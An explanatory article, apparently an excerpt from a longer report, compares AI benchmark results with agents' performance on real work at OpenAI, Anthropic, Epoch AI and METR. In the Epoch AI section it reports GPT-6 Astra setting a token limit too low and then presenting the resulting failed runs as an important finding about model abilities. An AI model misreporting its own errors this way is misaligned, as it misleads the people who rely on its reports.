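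### Code that passes but isn't good enough

SWE-bench counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's tests, but a maintainer also has to consider how easy the code will be to work with later. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by copying 40 lines from another function. The tests pass, but anyone who later changes one copy has to know about the other, so a careful maintainer would send the fix back.

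In 2025 METR gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR's staff read the passing code, none of it was ready to merge. It often lacked tests or documentation, or was badly formatted.

In 2026 METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, a summary of a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the reasons were poor code quality and broken project conventions.

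Maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that METR showed them, even though the projects had merged them all. METR's figure of about half already adjusts for this strictness. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they got one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise.

If half of GPT-5.2's passing solutions were good enough to merge, its 80% score on SWE-bench Verified would mean acceptable fixes for about 40% of the tasks. This estimate is rough because the study tested agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code.

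### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies can see how agents do on real work, not just tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. The table shows the share they finished without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

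| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably take and judged whether each task had succeeded. Nobody timed a person doing them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it changed its method for the November comparison.

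A task could count as successful even if a researcher had to help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. An intervention could mean correcting a serious mistake or just answering a question about which dataset to use.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the agents failed the other 75% of those coding tasks, but they may have completed some of them with help.

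Differences this large make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents have the success rates above, and researchers give them equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks. The agents will succeed on 52% overall. If the researchers switch to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68%, even though the agents have not improved.

OpenAI warned that a change in what researchers delegate could have affected its figures. Such a change could also have hidden some of the improvement, because people tend to give a better agent harder work. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks.

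Falling demand for human help at OpenAI also suggests that the agents are useful. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to. This is good evidence because it records what people did rather than how productive they felt.

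The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October at public prices. Some of that increase could come from researchers switching to more expensive models, and an agent can run up a large bill without producing anything useful.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access. The trade was hypothetical, and METR's first productivity trial is a reason to be wary of such estimates. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement.

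Using a different measure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent could lead a task and still need several corrections, so the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

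### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style time horizon. By this method, the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours.

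Naam calculates that this 26.7-hour horizon is 133 times the one implied by OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Google published comparable data in the model card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratio there is 177, which implies a horizon of about nine minutes.

Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is plausible even though the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter for it to rise from 50% to 80%. If the typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, then the METR curve that passes through October's 46% and 35% has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66. Its 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

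One of the three objections Naam acknowledges is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert, because it covers more than software and a model can be better at some subjects than others. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering.

The two-point difference between its overall and software scores matters little, since using the software score would shorten the estimated horizon by about a fifth. The industry's best ECI score has risen by about 19 points a year, and METR's horizons have doubled about 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly six points.

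A bigger problem is that the conversion goes far beyond the range METR has measured well. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would therefore imply a 50% horizon of about 107 to 160 hours, but METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier tasks.

A different calculation gives a gap that is still large, but less than half the size of Naam's. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in early February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model would have had a 50% horizon of about 44 hours by 1 September. Its 80% horizon would be about 7 to 11 hours, or 37 to 56 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

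A lead by Anthropic could explain a factor of about four in the gap between benchmark estimates and internal results, but not the rest. The 26.7 hours is an estimate for the best model from any company, and OpenAI's researchers may have been using weaker ones. But when Naam compares each company's internal results with the benchmark estimate for its own models, the ratios are still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

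The remaining objection is that some tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a crash after someone has deleted the logs. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but the faults in SWE-bench show that they sometimes miss some.

Even a few impossible tasks greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, its 94% horizon is a fifth as long as its 80% horizon, so an agent that could reliably do one-hour tasks would seem limited to 12-minute ones. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

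The two measures also differ in whose time they use. METR timed newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time one of its own researchers would need. If so, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. A factor of five from this and another factor of five from impossible tasks would together explain a 25-fold difference, out of the 33-fold difference between the measures.

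Those factors are guesses, since the share of impossible tasks is unknown and OpenAI's projects may not resemble METR's. But they show that the ratio of 33 doesn't mean METR's chart is wrong by that much. METR has found gaps this large between kinds of work before, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software.

Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employee can hand over to an agent. Naam considers the original *AI 2027* scenario an even worse guide, with horizons more than 110 times as long as those at either company. A manager who read "26.7 hours at 80%" and gave an agent three days of messy work would probably be disappointed.

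### Doing Epoch AI's work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background information and use the tools themselves. Reviewers then graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

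The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who relied on the report would have reached a false conclusion, even if most of the code was sound.

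In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Epoch AI's designer made a simple, clear one. An automatic test would probably miss this problem, because the crowded chart could be accurate in every detail.

Newer models haven't met the employee standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. The two had the highest ECI scores, but neither met the standard.

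The test is stricter than many jobs require, since a flawed draft can still save time if the mistakes are easy to find. It also leaves out some of the models' successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

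Paid freelance work shows a similar gap. A reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

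### When the work is judgement

Epoch AI's results include some tasks that depend on judgement, and METR has tested judgement more directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that are relevant to automating AI research and whose results are hard to check automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

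In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is closer to reviewing a research plan than to fixing a bug. Tests can expose a flaw in a program, but an argument can sound reasonable throughout and still depend on a bad assumption.

Designing a good test of AI is hard for people too, as the history of SWE-bench shows. The designer has to guess how a model might cheat, which skills the task really needs, and whether the test will still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones in six months. It can take that long to find out whether the guesses were right, so there is no quick feedback for training a model to design tests.

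Models got better at designing tests but still fell short of what METR needed. METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless a design can pass the bar without being worth using.

### Far behind, or falling further behind?

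A model can be much worse at real work than at benchmarks and still be improving just as fast at both. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse how good AI is at a task with how fast it is improving. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

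If real-work horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they are about five doublings behind but grow at the same rate. They would reach today's benchmark level in 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in 25 months if it is five months. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's data, where errors that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 did not change the doubling time.

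Naam argues that the gap isn't constant. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's published success rates support both views, depending on the horizon used. The curve through the March figures of 23% and 13% has a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so this horizon grew 2.6-fold by October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its original seven months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

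| Calculated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% row is the less reliable of the two. All four success rates behind the table are below 50%, so the 80% figures depend on extrapolating the curve to much shorter tasks. If some tasks are impossible at every length, the curve will also flatten as agents improve, because they will approach a ceiling on short tasks while still gaining on long ones. The 80% horizon would then grow slowly even if agents were rapidly getting better at all the possible tasks.

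But the slow growth could also be real. Agents may learn to do longer jobs but still misunderstand short requests or skip checks almost as often as before. A researcher who wants to hand over a 15-minute task without checking the result would then notice little improvement, while a colleague who gives agents half-day tasks and expects to redo some of them would notice a lot.

METR's study of maintainers also suggests a growing gap. The share of changes that maintainers would accept seems to have risen more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR was less sure of this trend than of the gap's existence.

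Epoch AI's experience is mixed. When Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his own tasks in February 2026, AI failed all of them. By October, on a different set of tasks, models could do at least the basic chart task, and the leading models met almost two-thirds of the requirements on the rest. Because the tasks differed, the two results don't show how fast AI improved.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A company could help by keeping a fixed sample of real assignments, including ones that agents had failed, and giving them to each new model with the same people judging the results. The judges would also need to grade some human work without knowing which it was, because if they became stricter over time, their scores could hide an improvement. OpenAI already has the assignments. Trying this at Anthropic would be especially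 useful, since Naam found little comparable data from the company.
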